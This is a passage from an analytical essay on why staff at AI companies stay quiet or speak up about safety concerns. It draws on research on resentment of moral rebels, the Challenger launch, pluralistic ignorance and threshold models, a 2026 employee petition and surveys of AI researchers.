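Fear of blacklisting is partly a fear of what other people in the field think, though it appears in surveys as a fear about careers. Managers at other companies would blacklist an employee only if they heard that she was difficult and believed it. They would probably hear it from people who had worked with her, since AI safety is a small field in which researchers often change employers and recommend one another. The respondents who told Movchan that they feared blacklisting may therefore have been worried about both their colleagues' opinions and their future income.

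Inside a company, too, a bad reputation can cost an employee money without anyone breaking a rule. If engineers find a reviewer tiresome and say so when her manager asks for feedback, she may get a smaller share grant the following year. She would feel this as a financial penalty, but her manager would see it as an ordinary assessment of her work, and the engineers might not know they had affected her pay.

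Money alone does not easily explain the wave of public criticism in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did not alter anyone else's contract or shares. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list on the stock market within a year, which gave many employees an unusually good reason to avoid trouble. Yet within days of the resignation, staff at several companies were criticising the industry under their own names. The difference was that they could now see how many others agreed with them.

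Someone who thinks money matters most could reply that speaking as part of a crowd also protects people financially. A company can easily dismiss one critic, but it would seriously harm itself by dismissing hundreds of researchers whom its rivals want to hire. On that reading, people spoke because doing so had become less financially risky. The protection was limited at best, since within weeks OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of those who had posted, for reasons they dispute.

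The planned listings may also affect how colleagues respond to someone who asks for a slowdown. If investors expected slower growth, the shares might sell for less, and everyone who held them would be poorer. An engineer with $2 million in unsold shares might call such a colleague a doomer because he thinks her fears are silly or because she threatens the money he was counting on for a house, and he may not know which.

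## Whether labels and ridicule make people keep quiet

An engineer may also feel accused by a colleague who asks for a slowdown, and resent her for it, since if she thinks a launch is reckless, she presumably thinks less of the people working on it. Psychologists have studied this kind of resentment in experiments about burglary suspects, vegetarians and handmade rugs, and management researchers have asked employees why they keep quiet. Ridicule can silence cautious staff only if colleagues dislike people who object, this dislike harms the objector in some way, and others keep quiet to avoid the same harm. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately, and outside AI companies.

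### Why people resent someone who refuses

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four experiments on how people see someone who refuses on principle to do what they themselves have just done. In most of the experiments, participants read about three burglary suspects, two white men and a black man, and chose the one they thought was guilty. The descriptions made the black man the obvious culprit. Participants then read a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either accused the black man or refused to choose and called the task biased and offensive. They then rated that person. A separate group read the same forms and rated the writer without having accused anyone first.

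The onlookers' ratings help to distinguish feeling reproached from disagreeing. Onlookers read the same words, so if the refusal was simply rude or mistaken, they should have disliked its writer too. In the third experiment, which had 117 participants, all men, those who had accused the black suspect gave the obedient writer an average rating of 1.63 and the refuser 0.53, while onlookers showed no clear preference. In the first experiment, 60 people either made a speech against their own beliefs or only watched, and the onlookers preferred the person who refused to make the speech, by 0.90 to 0.07. These figures come from Replication Index's critical review, *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*.

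The men who had accused the suspect also expected the refuser to reject them, and this expectation statistically explained much of their dislike. In the fourth experiment, before reading the refusal, some participants wrote about a time when they had lived up to a value important to them. These participants did not reject the refuser. Writing the essay probably made them feel better about themselves, though it gave them no new reason to agree with him.

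But taking part can also change what someone honestly believes. A participant who has just accused a suspect had to think of reasons and may find them convincing. An engineer who has spent six months on a model may know more than an onlooker about why it is safe. The experiments therefore don't completely rule out disagreement as a cause of the dislike.

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 students who ate meat for three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students also rated the morality of both groups on a seven-point scale. They rated vegetarians only 0.32 points above meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. Students who expected a bigger gap tended to give more negative words (a correlation of −0.52).

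That correlation might just mean that people who dislike vegetarians assume the worst of them. In a second study, Minson and Monin therefore randomly assigned 255 meat-eating students to consider how vegetarians would judge them either before or after rating vegetarians. Those who imagined being judged beforehand rated vegetarians more harshly, at 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale. Because the order was random, differences of opinion about meat are unlikely to explain the result. But the 0.17-point gap is too small to make anyone an outcast.

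The students also overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat-eaters' morality at −1.14, where zero meant average. The vegetarians actually rated it at −0.33. If engineers make the same mistake about safety researchers, a researcher could avoid some resentment by telling the product team that she doesn't think they are bad people.

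Disparaging someone might even make her message easier to accept. Students who had imagined being judged by vegetarians and then rated them harshly were slightly less attached to eating meat than students who had not yet had a chance to rate them. Minson and Monin hadn't predicted this, the difference was marginal, and they call their explanation speculative. If it is right, an engineer might call a colleague a doomer and then agree to her extra tests.

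### Failed replications and a test with teammates

The burglary experiments have not replicated well. In 2015, a project that repeated about 100 published psychology experiments reran the fourth burglary experiment online. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) reports that 20 of the 75 participants read the obedient form, 28 read the refusal, and 27 read the refusal after writing about a value. Participants again preferred the obedient writer to the refuser, by 0.98 to 0.27 among those who had not written about a value, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an online catalogue of replications, lists a second attempt, which also failed.

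Monin objected that the 2015 team had not consulted him and had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question. That could explain why the essay made no clear difference, but not why the basic preference for the obedient writer was so uncertain. According to Replication Index, a larger sample might have confirmed that preference, and the original results cluster suspiciously close to the threshold for statistical significance, which can happen when researchers report selectively. People who have gone along with something probably resent those who refuse, but less than the 2008 article suggests.

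*When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) provides further support. In one experiment, 186 employees completed a hiring exercise that was biased in favour of a white man, then read how someone else had responded to it. They rated a low-ranking person who refused to take part 3.16 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.06 for one who complied.

In another study, 134 students analysed a business case about selling handmade rugs with online teammates who were really a computer script. In some sessions, a teammate refused to finish because child labour might be used to make the rugs. The students wrote feedback to that teammate, and two coders scored it from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative). The average score was 3.48 for an ordinary member who objected and 1.47 for one who complied. When the teammate was the leader, the scores were much closer, at 2.60 and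 2.06. Wellman and colleagues think this is because people expect leaders to take moral stands and subordinates to do as they are told.

All the participants in these two experiments had done the task themselves. Without onlookers for comparison, it is harder to tell whether participants felt reproached or were just irritated. The rug objector had also left the team's report unfinished when each member of the best team would win $50, and one student's feedback called this selfish. A reviewer who delays a launch may similarly annoy colleagues who don't feel morally judged.

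The third experiment used real workplaces and gives less cause for worry. Wellman and colleagues asked 239 working adults to recall a colleague who had known about misconduct, often theft, rudeness or sexual harassment, and had either objected or not. On average, objecting made no difference to how warm the colleague seemed. High-ranking objectors seemed warmer than high-ranking people who kept quiet, while low-ranking objectors seemed colder than their quiet peers, with average warmth ratings of 4.10 against 4.63. But this second difference was not statistically significant without adjusting for how well the participant and the colleague had got on beforehand. Most of these objectors, unlike the ones in the laboratory, had not refused to do their own work. They also had an easier case to make than someone objecting to a launch date, about which reasonable people can disagree.

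### How managers rate people who challenge them

A manager's dislike can do more damage than a colleague's. Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) uses a field study and two experiments to examine how managers respond to criticism. It distinguishes "challenging" voice, which seeks to change accepted policies or practices, from "supportive" voice, which defends them. The field study collected data from managers at 281 restaurants and from those managers' supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Challengers received worse performance ratings and less support for their ideas. Burris found that superiors' sense of threat and their doubts about challengers' loyalty helped explain this.

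When a company has already set a launch date, a tester who asks to move it is challenging the plan, and a colleague who defends it is supporting the plan. Burris's results suggest that their manager may rate the tester lower even if her argument is just as good. *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009), from his university's news service, UT News, reports that his research indicates employees who fear repercussions are not just being paranoid. All of this can happen without ridicule, and even if the tester's peers don't have a low opinion of her.

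Wellman and colleagues note that other researchers have found that employees who speak up get better evaluations. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, by Burris, Detert and Romney, also treats the evidence as conflicting, and looks at involuntary departures as well as performance ratings. The results may depend on what employees ask for. A tester makes her manager's job easier by finding a faster way to run a safety check, but not by asking to stop a launch.

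Many employees also arrive with fixed ideas about when it is unsafe to speak. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined these beliefs in four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. They found that people hesitated to make even suggestions that would help the company. A blog post, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five beliefs they identified. Employees assume that:

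- a boss will take criticism of a project as criticism of himself
- they need solid data or a solution before they speak
- they should not go over the boss's head
- they should not embarrass the boss in front of others
- speaking up has bad consequences for the person who does it

Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped explain silence that other known causes couldn't. People take such rules for granted, so a new tester might follow them even at a company where nobody had ever mocked or punished anyone for raising a concern. The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is especially awkward for someone worried about future models, because she can't test them yet.

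### Fear of a label

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also studying part-time for a business degree, and asked them directly about labels. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them. The researchers counted how many people mentioned each reason, and interviewees could give more than one.

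| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Lack of experience or tenure | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label or image | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
| A poor relationship with the supervisor | 20% |

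Fear of a label was the most common fear, mentioned by twelve people, but nine mentioned retaliation, so the order could have changed if two people had answered differently. The labels they feared, "troublemaker", "tattletale" and "complainer", describe someone as a nuisance, whereas "doomer" describes someone as holding a mistaken belief and might be easier to bear among colleagues who share that belief.

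Several interviewees cared about labels mainly because of the consequences. Milliken and colleagues describe how an employee with a bad label loses people's trust, then their cooperation, and eventually can't do her job well enough to be promoted. A woman at a financial services firm said that after someone was labelled difficult, it was "very, very difficult to get any work done". But a consultant worried more about losing her colleagues' affection than about promotion, and said she feared becoming "an outcast in the family".

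These interviews are good evidence that people fear labels and believe the fear keeps them quiet. However, the interviewees may have misremembered their reasons, and most were fairly young and inexperienced. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who felt the same fear and spoke anyway. Elizabeth Morrison, one of the interviewers, later worked with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan on three studies that emphasised a different cause. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes their laboratory experiment, survey of healthcare workers and survey across many industries, which together suggested that feeling powerless plays a key part. An employee who feels powerless may keep quiet even among colleagues who like and respect her.

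In *Jeer Pressure* (2000), Leslie Janes and James Olson showed students videotapes in which a person mocked somebody else, mocked himself or mocked nobody. Students who had watched somebody else being mocked were afterwards more likely to go along with other people's opinions and more afraid of failing. This supports the idea that ridicule can inhibit people who only witness it. However, the experiment measured behaviour only minutes later, and the students had much less reason to speak their minds than a tester who thinks a model is dangerous.

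A single ally can make people much more willing to disagree with a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person in the room answered correctly, they repeated it only about a quarter as often. The correct answers were obvious, so many participants probably went along to avoid standing out. A tester who is unsure whether her model is safe has a further reason to follow the majority, because her colleagues may know something she doesn't.

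What people say they would do is an unreliable guide to whether they will speak up. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing predicted intentions to report more strongly than they predicted actual reporting. A factor may therefore matter less when employees face a dilemma than when they imagine one. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complained that later researchers kept repeating this concern about intentions without testing it.

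Research on whistleblowing also leaves out most disagreements over launch dates, because a common definition of whistleblowing covers only disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices. *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, quotes this definition.

It is also unclear whether people who have suffered for speaking up once keep quiet the next time. *Reactions to morally motivated deviance*, a review of research on why people dislike those who act on principle, warns only that hostile reactions may have this effect.

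### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was a mechanical engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the boosters' segments. In early 1985 Boisjoly inspected boosters from a launch in unusually cold weather and found that gas had leaked past some of the rings. He suspected that the cold had made the rubber too stiff to seal the joints quickly. In a memo that July, he warned Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, that the problem could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a small team to work on the seals, but its members complained that they couldn't get the help they needed.

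On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger was due to launch, forecasters expected a night well below freezing in Florida. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch if the joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA officials were dismissive, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

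Boisjoly had not kept quiet. He told the presidential commission on the accident that he had had his say, and that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's views and then decide. He also said NASA had expected the engineers to prove that a launch would be unsafe, when it normally asked them to prove that it was safe. They couldn't prove it unsafe with the data they had, partly because gas had also leaked on a warm day. The remark about April came close to ridicule, but it was Boisjoly's managers who gave way after hearing it. They also needed to keep NASA as a customer, which may explain their decision better than embarrassment does.

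After the accident, Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified about the argument before the launch. Thiokol kept him on but cut him off from NASA and the work on new seals. He said that colleagues shunned him and that one threatened to leave his own children on Boisjoly's doorstep if Boisjoly wrecked the company. Boisjoly became ill, went on leave in the summer of 1986 and never returned to his job. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

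Outsiders admired Boisjoly and many insiders resented him, much as the burglary experiments would predict. But feeling reproached doesn't seem to explain all of the resentment. Boisjoly's testimony threatened everyone who depended on Thiokol, including the engineers who had opposed the launch and had no obvious reason to feel reproached. The man who mentioned his children was afraid of losing his wages.

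Allan McDonald, who outranked Boisjoly and represented Thiokol at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch approval. After he told the commission about the engineers' objections, Thiokol moved him to a lesser job. Members of the commission and Congress protested, and the company then put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints. He stayed at the company until 2001. His rank may have protected him, as Wellman and colleagues' results would suggest, but political support probably mattered more.

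### What carries over to AI companies

The public record on AI companies covers mostly senior or well-known people, whom Wellman and colleagues would expect to suffer least for objecting. Milliken's interviewees most often gave inexperience as their reason for keeping quiet, so a first-year tester might keep a concern to herself even if her colleagues would have treated her well for raising it.

Cautious staff at these companies also have more allies than most of the objectors in the experiments. At Anthropic, where so many staff signed the July 2026 petition, someone who raises a concern is unlikely to be the only concerned person in the room. Asch's results suggest that even one visible ally would help. Having many allies across the company may help less on a product team with only one cautious member, and knowing that colleagues agree is different from hearing them say so in a meeting.

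In Milliken's account, a bad label eventually ruins a career because people stop cooperating with the person who has it. A safety researcher with offers from rival developers, as Josh Engels had, can escape a hostile team by changing employers, and so would have less reason to fear a label than someone without such offers.

Jacob Coxon is the closest match for a moral rebel, because what he said on leaving Anthropic implicated everyone who stayed. A simple version of the theory predicts that his former colleagues would resent him, yet some praised him. Others may have resented him without saying so. Still, the praise suggests that people who already half accept a reproach don't always react defensively to it.

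Joshua Achiam's respect for David Robinson's unideological criticism of OpenAI fits the theory better, because criticism of a company's planning probably makes engineers feel less guilty than being told their work is wrong. But Achiam may have just found Robinson's argument better, and one colleague's reaction isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How a company could check

If people are hostile because they feel reproached, those who worked on a launch should dislike a reviewer who objects to it more than equally well-informed staff on other projects do. They should also dislike her more when she says the launch is wrong than when she reports that a model failed a test. Researchers could test both predictions by having engineers read about an imaginary launch review. They would randomly vary the reviewer's wording and rank, and ask half the engineers to defend the launch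 in writing before reading her objection. Each engineer would then say whether he agreed with her, whether he thought she looked down on him, and whether he would want to work with her. If engineers who felt judged liked her less than engineers who agreed with her just as much but did not feel judged, disagreement could not easily explain the difference.

That experiment would measure dislike. To find out what keeps people quiet, a company could run an experiment in its real launch reviews. Before the meeting, each reviewer would write down whether she objected. The company would randomly decide whether her colleagues could see her name and, separately, whether her managers could. An independent auditor would know all the names and could ask follow-up questions. If reviewers objected more often when their names were hidden only from colleagues, fear of colleagues' opinions would be a likely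 reason for keeping quiet. If hiding names from managers made a bigger difference, concerns about pay and careers would probably matter more.

The company would need many reviews to detect a difference. If reviewers normally object 10% of the time and hiding their names from colleagues doubled that to 20%, researchers would need about 200 responses with names visible and 200 with names hidden to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the rate rose only to 15%, they would need nearly 700 of each. Thirty reviewers working on 12 launches would produce just 360 responses, and responses from the same person tend to be alike, so the study might have to involve several companies or include minor updates. In a small team, colleagues might recognise a reviewer by the concern she raises most often. The researchers would also have to check how many of the extra objections later tests confirmed,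 since people may object more carelessly when they are anonymous.

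## How many colleagues privately share the concern

A tester who thinks nobody else is worried about a launch may be wrong. Half her team might share her doubts and be keeping quiet because they also think they are alone. One frank meeting could then end the silence by showing people what the others think, without anyone having to change their mind. If she really is alone, the same meeting would mostly show her how many people disagree with her, and she would have to win them over one at a time.

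### What students got wrong about each other

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that most others do not. A well-known 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton University students tended to think people on campus drank too much, but believed that most other students approved. Such a mistake can become partly true, because people's attitudes may drift towards what they think the majority believes.

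Telling people that they misjudge their peers' views seems to help. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, assigned new students to discuss either how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking or how an individual decides whether to drink. Several months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

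*Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) studied concern about climate change, which is closer to the dispute over AI because it is also technical and people who worry about it also risk being called alarmists. In a pilot test with 89 students at Pennsylvania State University, only 30% realised that most of their fellow students were concerned about climate change.

Geiger and Swim then asked 305 students who did not doubt climate change to imagine working on a project with four classmates when the talk turned to the weather. The students rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who thought most students doubted climate change averaged −0.85, while those who correctly thought most were concerned averaged −0.23. Both groups leaned toward saying nothing, and beliefs about other students explained only about 3% of the variation in willingness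 to speak. Their beliefs about the American public made no difference.

The students who thought they were in the minority expected to seem less competent if they spoke, which helped explain their silence. They didn't expect to be significantly less liked. Geiger and Swim also found no link between what students believed about their peers and whether they expected to come across as alarmists or complainers. If engineers are similar, one who keeps quiet about a model may fear looking as if he doesn't understand it more than being called a doomer. But the students were imagining a single conversation, and Geiger and Swim suggest that fear of being disliked may matter more among people who will keep meeting, as engineers do. Some of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed said they feared being labeled.

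In a second experiment, 194 students in classrooms reported their views on climate change with clickers, then saw a graph that supposedly showed how the class had answered. The researchers had prepared the graphs beforehand and chosen at random whether most of the class would appear concerned. Students were more willing to join a discussion when the graph matched their own opinion, including those who doubted climate change. Publicising how many people at a company favour caution might therefore silence engineers who think the danger is exaggerated. Telling students that concern was rising or falling had no effect.

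It is also debatable how wrong the students in the pilot test were. When Geiger and Swim screened students for the first experiment, 38% described themselves as concerned or very concerned and another 27% as "cautious". The concerned students were a majority only if the cautious ones were included, so a student who thought his classmates were only mildly concerned was not far wrong. Anyone counting worried employees at an AI company would also have to decide whether to include the cautious ones.

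### How one person can end a silence

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers choices whose consequences for a person depend on how many others make them, such as joining a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, since they have more to lose if few others join. A first-year tester would presumably have a higher threshold for criticising a launch than a famous researcher.

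Granovetter's example was a crowd on the edge of a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 employees deciding whether to criticise a launch. Suppose each employee has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must speak before they will. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with a threshold of 1. Those two prompt the employee with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

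Now consider a second company, where the employee with a threshold of 1 is slightly more timid and has a threshold of 2. The first person speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so there is one critic and 99 silent colleagues. An outsider would probably describe the first company as rebellious and the second as content apart from one critic, although 99 of the 100 employees have the same thresholds in both. Granovetter warned that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

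Let r(t) be the share of people who have spoken by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. By the next step, everyone with a threshold of r(t) or lower has spoken, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r. The protest grows in the first company because F(1%) is 2%, and stops at 1% in the second because F(1%) is 1%.

These sudden jumps also occur with less contrived thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution in which the average person would join once 25 of 100 others had. When the standard deviation was slightly below about 12.2, roughly six people joined, but when it was slightly above, nearly everyone did.

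A resignation can prompt other employees to speak even if it tells them nothing new about the model. Suppose that, after the first critic in the second company has spoken, a researcher outside the group of 100 resigns and denounces the launch. Two people have now spoken, so the two employees with a threshold of 2 speak as well. That makes four, and soon all 100 have spoken.

A petition can have the same effect by publishing the number of signatures. An employee who would speak only if 500 others did can't easily count them around the office, but he can read the total on a website. He may still give the most weight to people he knows. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% stays out when he sees that 48 of 100 people have joined. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those have joined, and he counts each acquaintance twice, he sees the equivalent of 63 out of 120, or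 52.5%, and joins. A teammate's signature might therefore influence an engineer more than several from another company.

Chance alone can also make teams at the same company behave very differently. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population whose thresholds for joining in were spread evenly from 0% to 99% of the crowd. About 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% would stop after one person. More than half would be silent or nearly so, even though they came from the same population as crowds in which many people joined.

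People's thresholds for speaking up don't show why they wait. Macy and Evtushenko, who revised Granovetter's model, mention fear of social disapproval, the burden of taking part and the temptation to let others do the work. One engineer might want 50 colleagues to speak before him because he fears ridicule, another because he could lose $1.25 million in unvested shares. Both would speak once 50 others had, so a burst of criticism doesn't reveal why people had kept quiet.

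*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal from May 2026, applied similar reasoning to AI companies. Each researcher would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for an agreed number of months if enough people at every frontier company made the same promise. The organisers would keep the names secret until then and publish only running totals, so nobody would have to go first.

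The proposal also lists reasons why people might refuse. Organisers would have to check where each person worked without alerting the employer, and a company could dismiss anyone who walked out. Dismissed staff on some American work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. An employee could face all of these obstacles even if every colleague agreed with her.

### The Pacing the Frontier petition

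On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a much more modest request. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

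The signatories asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) described the request accurately in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* wrongly reported that the signatories had begged the government to slow AI development.

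The open letter's careful wording made it easier for people with quite different views to sign. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the drafters for avoiding words such as "pause" and for not spelling out the worst dangers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. His colleague Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan. Jan Leike also signed, as did Joshua Achiam, who in 2024 had told the "Right to Warn" signatories that they were making a serious error.

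John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An anonymous poll could tell the signatories that many of their colleagues agreed with them. Signing publicly also showed them that the other signatories knew this, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea later as one person's eccentricity.

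But the petition is a poor measure of courage, because many bosses supported it. Besides Dario Amodei, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, though OpenAI said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future". A prominent OpenAI employee known online as roon was listed under that name and explained that the organisers had thought it "cooler" than a real one. The casual explanation suggests that roon didn't expect colleagues to shun people for signing.

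The petition grew from 1,171 names to 1,224 by the day after publication, and to more than 1,250 within days, an increase of about 7%. One would expect a larger increase if the public total had emboldened many frightened people. However, staff had been circulating the petition privately, and Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* mentions that Bloomberg had reported this before publication. Many employees may have learned then how much support the petition had.

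On the evening of 28 July, AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated the rough signing rates that thezvi reproduces. He searched the petition's website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the number of employees LinkedIn listed for that company.

| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
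| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The LinkedIn figures are unreliable because people write their own profiles and may leave an old job listed as current. LinkedIn's figure for OpenAI is more than twice the roughly 4,500 employees the company is thought to have. If the smaller figure is right, 7.8% of its staff had signed. Huxiu's estimate that a quarter of Anthropic's employees signed would imply a staff of about 2,200, well under half of LinkedIn's count. Anthropic's rate was clearly higher than OpenAI's on any of these figures, but it is uncertain whether it was 10% or 25%.

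The rates also don't measure how many people agreed with the petition. An employee who didn't sign may have opposed it, thought it too weak, disliked petitions or been on holiday. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on well-known researchers, which would have left out many ordinary employees.

Whether anyone on her own team signed may matter more to a cautious tester. If signatories were spread evenly and Trask's rates were right, a team of ten at Anthropic would have a 64% chance of including at least one. The chance would be 29% at OpenAI and 17% at Google. But signatories probably cluster in research and safety, so a product team's chances would be lower.

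Even a teammate who signed the statement might not support her request for two more weeks of tests. He could believe the world needs a way to slow AI and still think his own company should launch on time, because a rival would gain from the delay. The statement cites competitive pressure as the reason companies need outside help. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many colleagues share her fears, but weaker evidence that they would back her request.

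### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that many people in the industry privately feared that superhuman AI systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The next day he described his decision to resign as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that had eventually "snapped".

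The Anthropic employee who said Coxon's statement was what they had all been saying added, "It's just public-facing now." If that is right, pluralistic ignorance is a poor description of Anthropic, since staff there already knew that many of their colleagues were worried. Coxon would then have told the public, and perhaps employees at other companies, something his own colleagues took for granted. But by "all" the employee may have meant everyone in the group chat, and group chats tend to attract people who agree with one another. People with an unusual opinion also often overestimate how many others share it.

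A dozen employees told reporters, in an account carried by The Irish Times, that staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed Coxon's posts in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. The use of encrypted chats suggests that some were hiding the discussions from their employers, though they may also have wanted to keep colleagues out. Some joked that they had lost track of all their private safety chats, or of how many open letters they had signed. These employees, at least, had many chances to learn that others shared their concern.

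Those who then spoke publicly had different concerns. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, but also wrote that the risk from present models was low. Andreas Kirsch feared near-term risks, long-term risks or both. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, thought AI could go badly in several ways and called the pace of development "frankly terrifying", but said that no single company or country could solve the problem. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, wrote that Coxon was right and that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

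Several of these people worked on safety, and Turner's job had been to think about how to prevent such a disaster, so their colleagues can't have been very surprised. A public statement from a salesperson or a product manager would have been better evidence that the concern extended beyond the people already known for it.

Two days after the resignation, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced a more organised effort, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aimed to create stronger safeguards and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". She suggested that people wondering whether to quit should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". A group could make speaking up less risky for each member, and they would know in advance that others would support them.

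Connor Leahy attributed the earlier silence to people's fear of seeming too alarmist. This is plausible for some AI researchers, though he was describing other people's motives. The students in Geiger and Swim's experiments did not seem to hold back for that reason, but they had no careers at stake.

Speaking up became easier for another reason. Within days, Altman and Amodei came out in favour of slowing down, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported them. An employee at any of these companies who asked for slower development could then say that the people in charge agreed. That would reassure someone worried about her job, and probably also someone worried about looking foolish.

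### What surveys of AI researchers found

Petitions and posts come from people who want to be heard. Surveys can also reach people who would never sign anything, but the results depend heavily on the questions.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 4,260 researchers that University College London ran in mid-2024, and Tech Brew (2025) gives some further results. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises a larger 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the details.

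| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
| UCL, 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries you most | 3% named existential risk |
| UCL, 2024 | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 87% said benefits outweigh or balance risks |
| UCL, 2024 | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible | 29% said yes, about 40% said no |
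| Field, 2025 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field, 2025 | Whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% agreed |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | What should happen to the pace of frontier development | 39.2% said slow it, 15.7% pause it, 25.5% keep it |

The 3% figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it is not strong evidence that few fear it, because the question allowed each person only one main worry. A further 4% mentioned alignment and control. Many more could have placed extinction second. For example, a researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone might still have named malicious use, the most common answer, because he considered it nearly certain.

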